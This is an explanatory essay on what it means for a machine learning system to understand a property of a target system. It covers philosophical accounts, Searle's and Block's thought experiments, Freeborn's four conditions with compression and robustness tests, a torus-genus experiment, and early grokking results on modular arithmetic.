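# What it means for a machine learning system to understand a property of a target system, and how to test for it

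## What philosophers and researchers mean by understanding

Machine understanding is the capacity, real or supposed, of a computer system to understand something, such as a language, a board game, the motion of a planet or the weather. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the phrase means. Some apply it to any system that does well at a task. Others reserve it for systems with the right kind of internal workings, and a few deny that any computer could understand something merely by running a program. The disagreement has practical consequences. For example, whether people accept an AI therapist may depend on what they think it understands about its patients.

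Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat understanding as a relation between an agent system and a target system, and they advise researchers to specify both. The agent system is whatever might understand, usually a trained model together with the fixed steps that feed it data and turn its output into an answer. The target system is the thing to be understood, such as the atmosphere, and the property of interest is a feature of it, such as wind speed. The question "Does ChatGPT understand language?" is vague until we specify whether it concerns word meanings or grammar, and whether the agent system is the model alone, the model with internet access, or the model plus the person who writes its prompts.

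People can disagree about understanding even when both ends are fixed. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On one test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. The table can be more accurate than the formula for the times it lists because its observations include the effect of air resistance, which the formula leaves out.

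Two scientists can accept all the same facts about LOOK-UP and EQUATION and still disagree about which program understands falling, because they disagree about what understanding is. A scientist who judges by test scores will choose LOOK-UP, while one who judges by how a program works inside will choose EQUATION, reasoning that it captures something about how falling works.

### Neural networks and their data

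Most of the systems now in dispute are neural networks, and nobody can tell at a glance whether a given network works more like the table or the formula. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers that the units produce in between are the network's internal states. They change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

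Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm runs the network on many examples, called the training data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep back other examples, called the test data, to measure how well the network does on cases not used in training. They often draw both sets from the same source, in which case a good test score shows success on new cases of a familiar kind. An out-of-distribution test is harder because it uses cases of an unfamiliar kind, such as photographs of everyday objects from odd angles. Memorisation is success that depends on stored training examples, and it tends to fail when the test examples don't resemble the stored ones.

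The goal a network is trained on does not determine how the network works inside. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a sceptical view that such a model only matches statistical patterns, much as a program could count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". They reply that the same training goal can also produce much more elaborate mechanisms, and that one model may contain both these and simple pattern matching.

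### Model-based and ability-based accounts

On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal properties, such as representations or algorithms. The usual candidate is an internal model, a part of the agent system whose states stand for states of the target system. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP only has a list of pairs.

The best argument for looking inside is that two systems can behave identically over some range and still seem to differ in understanding. LOOK-UP and EQUATION may give exactly the same answers when tested only on times in LOOK-UP's table and on heavy objects that air hardly slows, and they then differ only internally. Knowing how a system works inside also helps predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Someone who has read EQUATION's code can tell without running it that it will return about 30.6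 metres for 2.5 seconds.

One objection to model-based accounts is that a system may contain an internal structure that it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies the law. We would hesitate to say that this person understands it. Defenders can answer by requiring that the structure affect behaviour, which researchers can test by changing an internal state and watching the output. Beckmann and Queloz discuss such an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the state affected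 what the model wrote, but not how much about the bridge the model represents, or how accurately. A harder problem for model-based accounts is to say which internal properties matter for understanding. Researchers also have no fully dependable way of reading those properties, and much of their evidence about them is correlational.

Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use suggests that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Behaviourists went further and identified mental states with tendencies to behave. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a similar standard for intelligence, now called the Turing test. A machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

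Ability is often easier to inspect than internal structure, and it may be all that matters for a system that people use as a tool. An ability-based account can also explain what is wrong with LOOK-UP, which has nothing to return for a time that is missing from the table, while EQUATION can still answer. On this account, the 83% score measured a narrow ability.

It is hard to infer a system's ability from its observed performance. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests will narrow the possibilities, but any general ability covers more cases than anyone has tested. A competent system may also fail because the test conditions are awkward, and a poor one may score well because its developers tuned it to the test. AI researchers sometimes relate this last problem to Goodhart's law,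 the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Some accounts require both an internal representation and the ability to use it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld ties understanding to compression. In his account, a person understands something better if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. David Freeborn's four conditions for understanding a property also require an internal model and predictions from it.

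### Grasping, using and getting it right

These accounts derive from work on human understanding. Philosophers commonly contrast understanding with knowledge of single facts. Someone can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about rain, whereas understanding seems to involve seeing how things connect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm looks for the connections in the world, among things that depend on one another, and argues that grasping such a structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or will not change the others.

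James Woodward's version of this idea is the easiest to turn into a test. He holds that understanding something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, how far would the object have fallen in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6? Replacing the value of g in the formula gives 3.2 metres instead of 19.6. LOOK-UP has no g to replace. But somebody has to make the replacement, and a version of EQUATION with 9.8 fixed in its code would get the Moon question wrong while still being right about the effect of time. A system may therefore understand how a result depends on one factor but not how it depends on another.

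Henk de Regt holds that a scientist understands by having the skill to use a theory, for instance to apply it to new cases and draw inferences from it. Kareem Khalifa doubts that this adds much, arguing that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities and that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation. Bradford Skow gives a case that counts against Khalifa's view, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid but still does not understand why it turned red. Grimm doubts that this holds in general, since most of us understand why our eyes water over a chopped onion but could not describe the mechanism. The two examples are easier to reconcile if understanding comes in degrees, as most of these philosophers suppose.

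Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding must rest on truths. If it must, EQUATION may not understand falling after all, because its formula is strictly false of any object that falls through air. Catherine Elgin accepts that understanding can rest on claims that aren't strictly true. A paint sample may differ subtly from the actual shade and still show a customer what the shade is like, and she thinks idealised laws work in a similar way. Michael Strevens argues that idealisations are useful because they leave out factors that make no difference to what a scientist wants to explain. EQUATION's formula fits this account for a steel ball dropped from a table, where air resistance hardly matters, but it gives a badly wrong answer for a feather, where air resistance matters a great deal. Philosophers who insist on truth can accept both cases by saying that the understanding comes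 from the accurate part of the idealisation. Both views have much the same practical consequence for machines, which is that an internal model need not be exact, but someone has to specify for which property, and over what range, its errors are harmless.

### History and experience

Some philosophers add requirements to these core accounts. One is that the internal model or the ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with its target. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". The label itself has nothing to do with fruit, but it stands for strawberries because the people who assembled the training data put photographs of strawberries under it.

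The argument for the requirement is that a system's history seems to settle what its internal state is about when nothing else can. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex over many conversations, and that conversations with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Most people would say that it understands the Alex it has met rather than the other one, and neither its present internal state nor its abilities can explain why.

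The argument against making understanding depend on a system's history is that, once its internal states and abilities are settled, its history makes no difference to what it will do. Kvanvig defends a similar view about people. He imagines someone with dyslexia who reads a history book full of errors and, by a one-in-a-billion chance, misreads every error as a truth. In his view, the reader can come to understand the subject even through such luck. Grimm (2006) disagrees, arguing in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that luck can spoil understanding just as it can spoil knowledge.

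For language models, the dispute is about how direct the contact must be. They learn about strawberries from text, and some philosophers think this is enough, because the people who wrote the text had seen and eaten strawberries. Critics require sensory contact or an intention to communicate, which they say the models lack. LOOK-UP does rather well by this standard if its entries record measurements of real falls, but they cover only a handful of falls under particular conditions, which isn't enough for an understanding of gravity, however the entries were obtained.

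The other added requirement is conscious experience. It is most appealing when the target is a person, since someone who has never felt grief plausibly cannot fully understand a grieving friend. Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter may know the word, but her mother means that she has not experienced love.

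Requiring experience does not help much with falling objects, because there is no obvious reason to think either program has experience, yet the two seem to differ in understanding. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide in humans too. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter achieves lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they do not, and de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker role for experience, in which a system might need it to build an internal model of love, but the understanding would consist in having that model. There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine, so current tests are largely irrelevant to anyone who thinks understanding requires it.

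### The Chinese Room and the look-up machine

Two thought experiments from around 1980 still shape the debate, and both involve something like a look-up table. In the Chinese Room, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching some of the symbols with others. By following the rules, he passes out strings of characters that people outside take for the answers of a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer has nothing he lacks, so no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

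The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that if he memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he added that critics who find understanding in such a system will end up finding minds everywhere, since even his stomach processes information under some description. Ned Block and other philosophers have denied that memorising the rules would make Searle identical with the system. They think there would be two minds in one head, and the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would not be evidence that the other mind fails to understand it.

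Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut up in a room understands nothing, and propose putting the computer in a body with cameras and arms so that its symbols connect with real hamburgers. This is the history requirement in another form. Searle answered that a camera only gives the man more digits to process. Another proposal is to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and valves and claimed that there would obviously still be no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that the argument then no longer rests on what Searle himself would fail to understand. The remaining support, a feeling that waterworks cannot understand things, is much weaker. Critics also point out that we judge other people by their behaviour, and ask why machines should face a different standard.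 Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people, however we find out about it, and he later tied this closely to consciousness.

If the Chinese Room argument works, it counts against every program. The man in the room could follow rules that compute ½gt² or rules that send him to a table, and in either case he need not know that the rules have anything to do with falling. So the argument gives no reason to rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP.

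In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He first revised the Turing test, because human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, picked out key words such as "father" and returned stock replies, yet Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered the view that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity for conversations of limited length because its programmers have stored a sensible reply for every course the conversation could take, and the machine looks up each one. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence at all, although its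 behaviour is flawless.

He rules out only some ways of producing the behaviour, so a mind unlike a human's can still be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work on different principles, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

This case is awkward for ability-based accounts because the test that worked on LOOK-UP fails here. Asking about a new time exposed LOOK-UP's ignorance, but Block's machine already has an answer to every question that can be asked within the time limit. A defender of abilities can reasonably object that the machine merely passes on answers its programmers gave in advance, so its replies are not really its own. But that objection is about where the replies come from, so anyone who makes it is no longer judging by behaviour alone.

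Another reply is that no one could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 words. Even if only one sequence in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which needs only a possible machine. But if a real network of limited size succeeds on far more cases than it could store, it must be using some regularity in them. That regularity might be the one that governs the target system, or a cruder one that happens to give the same answers on the cases tried so far.

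### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

A property can constitute understanding, so that any system with the property understands by definition, or it can be evidence, which only makes it more likely that the system understands. Chen and colleagues think that many disputes about AI go wrong because researchers report a test score without saying whether they take it to constitute understanding or to be evidence of it.

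On a model-based account, a test score is only evidence of something inside the system. On an ability-based account, the score is also only evidence, unless the ability in question is the ability to pass that very test. Researchers almost never mean that, since they usually want to know about reasoning or language in general, and a test samples only a few cases. So on either account, the inference from the score to understanding can fail. It fails for LOOK-UP because the test asked largely about times that were in the table, which explains the 83% better.

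The inference also depends on the kind of system that took the test. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, partly because people who get such marks have generally studied cases and can apply what they learned to new ones. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. But an exam built for humans relies on assumptions about how humans arrive at their answers. Whether GPT-4's mark supports the same conclusion depends on whether those assumptions hold for the model, which the mark cannot establish.

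## Four conditions for understanding a property, worked through

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition of understanding that could apply equally to a person, an organisation or a neural network. An agent system understands a property of a target system insofar as it meets four conditions:

- The agent system contains an adequate model of some part of the target system.
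- The model tracks the property of interest without memorising it.
- Bridge principles connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target system.
- The agent system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn calls his definition of understanding thin because it leaves out consciousness, language and knowledge of causes. He does not claim that it captures the everyday meaning of the word, but he hopes it can help people who disagree about machine understanding identify where they disagree. Understanding in his sense comes in degrees. A system that only stores its training data has none, and most real systems fall between that and a compact model that works under a wide range of conditions.

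Freeborn takes his idea of adequacy from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who judges a model by its fitness for a particular task rather than its overall resemblance to its target. A railway map can distort every distance and still be adequate for working out where to change trains, though not for estimating the walk between two stations. For understanding, Freeborn requires at least that the model predict the property of interest accurately enough, and that it do so because it represents something about the target, not by luck. By this standard EQUATION is adequate for a dropped steel ball but not for a feather. Testers have to state the purpose and the tolerable error in advance, because otherwise any mistake could pass as a harmless idealisation.

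### Real patterns

The tracking condition relies on a distinction between capturing a pattern and merely recording data. Freeborn bases it on an example in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which makes five black bars. The program also added varying amounts of random noise. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, while in another the noise hides them completely.

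Dennett then considered how many bits it would take to send a frame. A bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. For the almost perfect frame, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a simple list of exceptions saves space only if fewer than about ninety dots are wrong. More efficient codes can save space even when more dots are wrong. If a quarter of them are wrong, the theoretical minimum for the exceptions is about 730 bits. For the frame where noise has obliterated the bars, the bit map is at least as short as a description of the bars plus the exceptions.

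Dennett concluded that data contain a real pattern whenever some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. According to McAllister, Dennett also proposed projectability as a criterion, meaning that the pattern continues to hold in further data. Freeborn requires a real pattern both to compress the data and to support predictions materially better than chance.

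The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones relies on the plain bars and allows for many errors, while Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but does more work for each prediction, and both can get rich. A neural network may likewise succeed by using a real pattern that its developers have not noticed or would not want it to use.

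### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a way of choosing between hypotheses. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* introduces it by comparing three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records fair coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence itself. The third has roughly four times as many 0s as 1s. Nobody can predict its next digit with certainty, but an efficient code can shorten it to about 7,200 bits.

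In the simplest version of the principle, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes likely take few bits. Freeborn counts a hypothesis as genuine compression only if

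L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data.

The inequality can be applied to LOOK-UP and EQUATION using Grünwald's example of data that Newton's law can compress, a table of falling objects. Suppose the table lists the distance fallen at 1,000 known times and each distance takes 20 bits to write down, so L(D) is 20,000 bits. LOOK-UP is this list, so it also takes 20,000 bits and compresses nothing. EQUATION might take 200 bits to describe, and if 6 bits are enough to correct the error in each prediction, the total is 6,200 bits. Another 1,000 measurements would add 20,000 bits to LOOK-UP but nothing to the formula. Freeborn suggests treating a description that grows in proportion to the number of training examples as a sign of memorisation.

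The term L(H) also keeps a complicated hypothesis from being chosen just because it fits the data closely. A polynomial with enough terms can pass exactly through every point in a data set, which makes L(D|H) tiny. But its coefficients take many bits to describe, which makes L(H) large, and it usually predicts new points badly.

The principle's weakness is that L(H) depends on the code. As Grünwald acknowledges, the same hypothesis may have a long description in one code and a short one in another. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for very long data but can decide the outcome for a small sample. Also, no program can find the shortest description of every data set.

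### Compression in neural networks

The number of bits needed to describe a neural network's weights is hard to determine because it depends on how precisely they are recorded. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid this difficulty with a method that never transmits the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of pictures, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. She sends them in blocks. After each block, Alice and Bob each train the same network in the same way on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. The more probability the network assigns to the correct label, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. By the end, Bob has every label and can train the final network himself.

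Yang and colleagues define the regret as the number of bits Alice used minus the number she would have needed if the final network had been available from the start. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on one measure of the description length of the weights. They also found a correlation above 0.9 between the regret and the gap between performance on training data and on new data, using two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that compression is correlated with success on new cases when they resemble the old ones, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar kinds of cases.

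Freeborn holds that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. It is necessary because data without a pattern gives a model nothing to capture. Someone who memorises 10,000 coin tosses can recite them all but is no better at predicting the next one. It isn't sufficient because a model can compress data by using a shortcut. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. A network that responds only to the ground can compress the labels very well and will do well on more photographs from the same source, but it will call a cow on a beach a camel.

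Freeborn describes a network like this as compressing noise rather than signal. That doesn't quite fit Dennett's definition, because the link between cows and grass is a real pattern in the photographs, and anyone could make money betting on it. But the pattern reflects where people photograph cows and has little to do with what makes an animal a cow. Testing for compression therefore cannot establish that a model tracks the intended property.

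### The pipeline and its bridge principles

Freeborn represents the whole path from a situation in the target system to a prediction as a series of steps:

Ω —ι→ X —r→ Z —g→ Y —δ→ Ŷ

The image classifier mentioned earlier, in which "class 949" stands for strawberries, illustrates them. Ω is the set of possible situations, such as bowls of fruit on a table. The encoding step ι is the camera and software that turn light into a list of pixel values, X. The network's earlier layers, r, turn the pixel values into internal states, Z. The later layers, g, turn those states into raw outputs, Y, which here are scores for the classes. The decoding step δ picks the class with the highest score and reports its name, Ŷ, which is "strawberry" if class 949 scores highest.

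Training determines r and g, while people usually choose ι and δ. The internal model consists of the states in Z that the network actually enters and the relations among them. It is a model of fruit only because of the bridge principles, which include the encoding and decoding steps. Freeborn does not require anyone to interpret the internal states, or the system to have a language or a mind. He also leaves open what ultimately makes a state stand for something. He thinks several theories would work, including some that appeal to how training selected the state.

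Since Freeborn counts bridge principles as part of the agent system, he has to limit which steps qualify. Without a limit, a person who already knows about fruit could take the meaningless numbers from an untrained network and invent, picture by picture, a way of decoding them into the right answers. Freeborn sets three requirements for including a step in the agent:

- The step is fixed when the system goes into use, and nobody selects it afterwards to make the system look successful.
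- The system carries out the step automatically in normal operation, without an outside evaluator supplying it.
- The step belongs to the system's own competence, in that it helps to get from situations in the target to outputs.

He adds a stronger requirement, functional integration, which means that the step and the learned part must form a single reliable competence. This rules out a step that is only attached to the learned part and whose contribution belongs to an outside user. Drawing the boundary around a whole pipeline is similar to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese Room.

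The derivation condition requires the agent system to have its own fixed procedure for turning situations into claims about the property. If a researcher later trains a probe to read some quantity from the agent system's internal states, the probe's success is evidence that the information is there, but it does not show that the agent system can derive anything from that information.

### The robustness test

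To check whether a system is merely memorising, Freeborn proposes changing features of the target that don't affect the property and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. Let ω be a situation, π a change of this kind, and p̂(S, ω) the value that the agent system S predicts for the property in that situation. The test requires that

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

for every situation in the intended domain and every change in a chosen family, Π. For the strawberry classifier, Π might include changes to the lighting, the tablecloth and the camera angle. The network that relies on grass and sand would fail a similar test as soon as someone moved a cow to a beach.

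The result depends on which changes the tester puts into Π. Turning a red strawberry green matters if the property is ripeness, but not if it is the kind of fruit. Freeborn accepts that this choice depends on the tester's interests. The tester also needs to know a good deal about what determines the property, which is a serious limitation in fields where scientists hope to learn this from the network.

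A program that answers "strawberry" to every picture passes the robustness test perfectly. This isn't a counterexample to Freeborn, who presents the test as a necessary condition only, and whose adequacy condition requires accurate predictions. But it does mean that a tester must measure accuracy too. Even accuracy can mislead if the test cases are lopsided, since the constant program will score 95% on a set in which 95 pictures out of 100 show strawberries. The remedy is to test sensitivity as well, by making a change σ that does alter the property, such as replacing the strawberries with raspberries and leaving everything else alone. The prediction should then match the new true value:

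p̂(S, σ(ω)) ≈ p(σ(ω))

LOOK-UP passes all of these tests for the times in its table. Its only input is a time, so painting the falling object blue does not affect its answer, and changing the time changes the answer correctly. Freeborn suggests that a robust system has probably achieved some compression. This inference fails for LOOK-UP, because the encoding step removes the irrelevant details before the model receives anything. It fails even more clearly for Block's conversation machine, whose replies would stay sensible however a tester varied the questions. Freeborn's account can still deny that the machine understands, because its description is as long as the list of conversations it covers. This judgment does not depend on who wrote the replies, but somebody must be able to examine the machine's insides or at least estimate its size.

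### Structure-preserving maps

Tracking can take several forms, and Freeborn concentrates on one he calls structural understanding. It requires a structure-preserving map h from states of the target system to states of the model. If target states a and b stand in a relevant relation R, then h(a) and h(b) must stand in the corresponding relation in the model. The map can ignore anything irrelevant to the property, so the model need not copy the whole target.

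Freeborn's example is a physics student who uses pen and paper to model a sample of barium-137m, an unstable form of barium. The property of interest is the number of undecayed nuclei at each moment. The student uses the equation

dN/dt = −λN

which says that the sample loses nuclei at a rate proportional to the number remaining. The bridge principles identify t with the time on the laboratory clock and N with the expected number of undecayed nuclei. They also fix the constant λ by a separate measurement of the half-life or by looking it up.

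The half-life of barium-137m is about 2.55 minutes, which makes λ about 0.27 per minute. Suppose the sample starts with a million nuclei. The student could wait 2.55 minutes, count the remaining nuclei and enter that number in the model. Or she could enter a million at the start and use the model to calculate the number 2.55 minutes later. Both methods give about 500,000. The map preserves structure because the two methods agree for any starting number and any waiting time.

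The model's predictions match the actual counts only on average, since each nucleus decays at random. With a million nuclei, the number left after one half-life will typically differ from 500,000 by about 500, an error of 0.1%. With only ten nuclei, the typical difference from the expected five is about 1.6, so the model predicts the actual count poorly. Freeborn would say that, besides being able to predict the decay, the student understands that the rate of loss depends on how many nuclei are left. Deriving this law from the structure of the nucleus would give her a deeper understanding.

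Structure-preserving maps are easy to find after the fact. Given any machine with a million distinct internal states, someone could pair those states, in the right order, with the stages of a decaying barium sample and call the machine a model of barium. Freeborn's requirements for bridge principles exclude this pairing because it plays no role in the machine's operation and because someone chose it to fit.

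### The torus experiment

Freeborn applies his conditions to a small network that learned the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The target system is a function that gives a number for every point in space:

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²

This number is zero on the surface of the torus, negative inside the tube and positive everywhere else. It is 3.51 at the centre of the hole and −0.49 in the middle of the tube. The property of interest is the genus of the surface, the number of holes through it, which is one here.

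The network takes the three coordinates of a point, passes them through two layers of 64 units and returns a single number. It has 4,481 adjustable parameters. Freeborn trained it to reproduce F at 262,144 points in a 64 × 64 × 64 grid inside a cube around the torus, and gave it no information about holes.

After training, a standard algorithm called marching cubes traced the surface on which the network's output is zero and approximated it with small triangles. Counting the corners, edges and faces of such a surface gives its Euler characteristic:

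χ = corners − edges + faces

For a closed, connected surface like this one, the number of holes is (2 − χ)/2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so χ = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 and there are no holes. The surface from the network had χ = 0 and therefore one hole. Although it consists of flat pieces, it has the same topology as a smooth torus.

Freeborn concludes that the network has a structural understanding of the genus. The experiment shows that a network can get a global feature of a shape right when its training data consist only of values at separate points. But it is weak evidence against memorisation, because marching cubes should also find one hole in a plain table of the training values. The grid points are only about 0.11 apart, while the hole is 2.6 across and the tube is 1.4 thick. The size of the network is better evidence. At 32 bits each, its parameters take about 143,000 bits,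 while a list of the 262,144 training values would take about 8.4 million. A full comparison would add the bits needed to correct the network's errors, but the network is far too small to store the values one by one.

The experiment also cannot show sensitivity, because it uses only one torus, so the genus never changes. A program that always printed "one hole" would give the same answer. A better test would train the same kind of network on a sphere and on a surface with two holes, and check that the counts were zero and two. This would test the training procedure rather than any single trained network, which seems reasonable because each network represents only one shape.

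### Whether the agent includes the surface extraction

The network returns only a number for each point, and the hole count comes from marching cubes and the Euler characteristic. Freeborn is inconsistent about whether these extra steps belong to the agent system. He includes them in the main text, and in one note he says that the agent derives the genus by applying them. But in another note he calls marching cubes a tool of the human investigator and not part of the agent system.

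If marching cubes is the investigator's tool, the network does not understand the genus by Freeborn's own definition. He holds that an investigator's later analysis can provide evidence about a model but cannot give the agent the ability to derive something from that model. The network might still understand a different property, the value of F at a given point, because it outputs that value.

If the agent includes marching cubes, the case that it understands the property is stronger. The extra steps are fixed, run automatically and help to produce the answer, so they appear to meet the three requirements for bridge principles. It is less clear that the agent meets the condition of functional integration, because marching cubes has no special connection with this network and works on almost any field of numbers, including one computed directly from the formula for F. One could fairly say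 that the network only supplies the surface and the algorithm does the counting.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different agent systems, which is why Chen and colleagues advise researchers to specify the agent. Freeborn's conclusion about the genus holds, at best, for the network together with the extraction steps. He should therefore drop the note that calls marching cubes an investigator's tool, and say that the whole pipeline, rather than the network alone, understands the genus.

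### Tamir and Shech's indicators

In an earlier paper, *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, Tamir and Shech (2023) avoid this boundary problem by offering indicators of understanding instead of a definition. They draw three from the philosophical literature: reliable and robust performance, information relevance, and well-structured representation. They treat these as stronger or weaker evidence that a system understands, and do not claim that present networks have minds.

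Tamir and Shech's terms only partly match Freeborn's. Reliability means success on new instances of the same task. Robustness means success on a related but different task, such as recognising cats in cartoons after learning from photographs, whereas Freeborn's robustness test concerns irrelevant changes within one task. A system has relevant information if its internal states keep what the task needs and discard the rest. Tamir and Shech illustrate good structure with a driver who has memorised directions for every journey in a city and another who has learned a map. The map involves less repetition and lets the second driver work out another route when a road closes.

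The relevance indicator rules out the constant predictor. A network that enters the same internal state for every picture discards all the relevant information along with the irrelevant. To measure relevance, Tamir and Shech use the information bottleneck, a method that compares how much information the internal states contain about the input with how much they contain about the correct answer. Ideally, they contain little information about the input beyond what is needed to determine the answer.

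However, this measure can miss memorisation because it covers only the internal states and leaves out how much the network itself depends on its training data. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a network memorises which labels go with which training inputs and still appears well compressed. They also show that the description length of the weights limits how much the network can depend on its training data. To rule out memorisation, a researcher therefore has to consider the size of the model, L(H), as well as the information in its states.

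Tamir and Shech have no counterpart to Freeborn's bridge and derivation conditions. They could count the torus network's well-organised surface as some evidence of understanding, whoever runs marching cubes. The price is that a collection of indicators never settles whether a system understands a particular property. Freeborn's conditions can settle it, provided that researchers specify the agent and collect a different kind of evidence for each condition:

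| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Adequate model | Accuracy on new cases, judged against a purpose and a tolerable error stated in advance |
| Tracking without memorising | Predictions that stay the same under irrelevant changes and change correctly with the property; a description that does not grow in proportion to the training data |
| Bridge principles | Inspection of the system in normal use, to confirm that its encoding and decoding steps are fixed, automatic and its own |
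| Derivation | Answers about the property that the system produces without an investigator's help, and that change when someone alters the internal model |

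## Modular addition: a network that moves from memorising to a rule

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The most relevant experiments here use a modulus of 113, so 110 + 5 = 2. The target system is a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and the property of interest is the correct answer to each.

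Unlike the torus experiment, this one lets a tester check for sensitivity, because the answer changes from pair to pair. The tester trains the network on part of the table and withholds the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 6 comes after 5, so a withheld pair need not resemble the training pairs that share its answer. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a clock, on which 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both make 3 though the pairs share no number. Memorising the training pairs therefore helps little with a withheld pair, and a blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. A rule for adding and taking the remainder works equally well on every pair.

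The rule is also much shorter than the table. Writing down one of 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule has the same length however many sums it covers.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to learn tables of this kind for a range of operations. In their best-known example, division with a modulus of 97, they used half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. It got hardly any of the withheld pairs right until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this late jump grokking.

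The wait grew quickly as the training data shrank. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% raised the typical wait by 40–50%. They did not work out what had changed inside their networks, but one clue was that the output weights of a network trained on modular addition lay in a ring when plotted.

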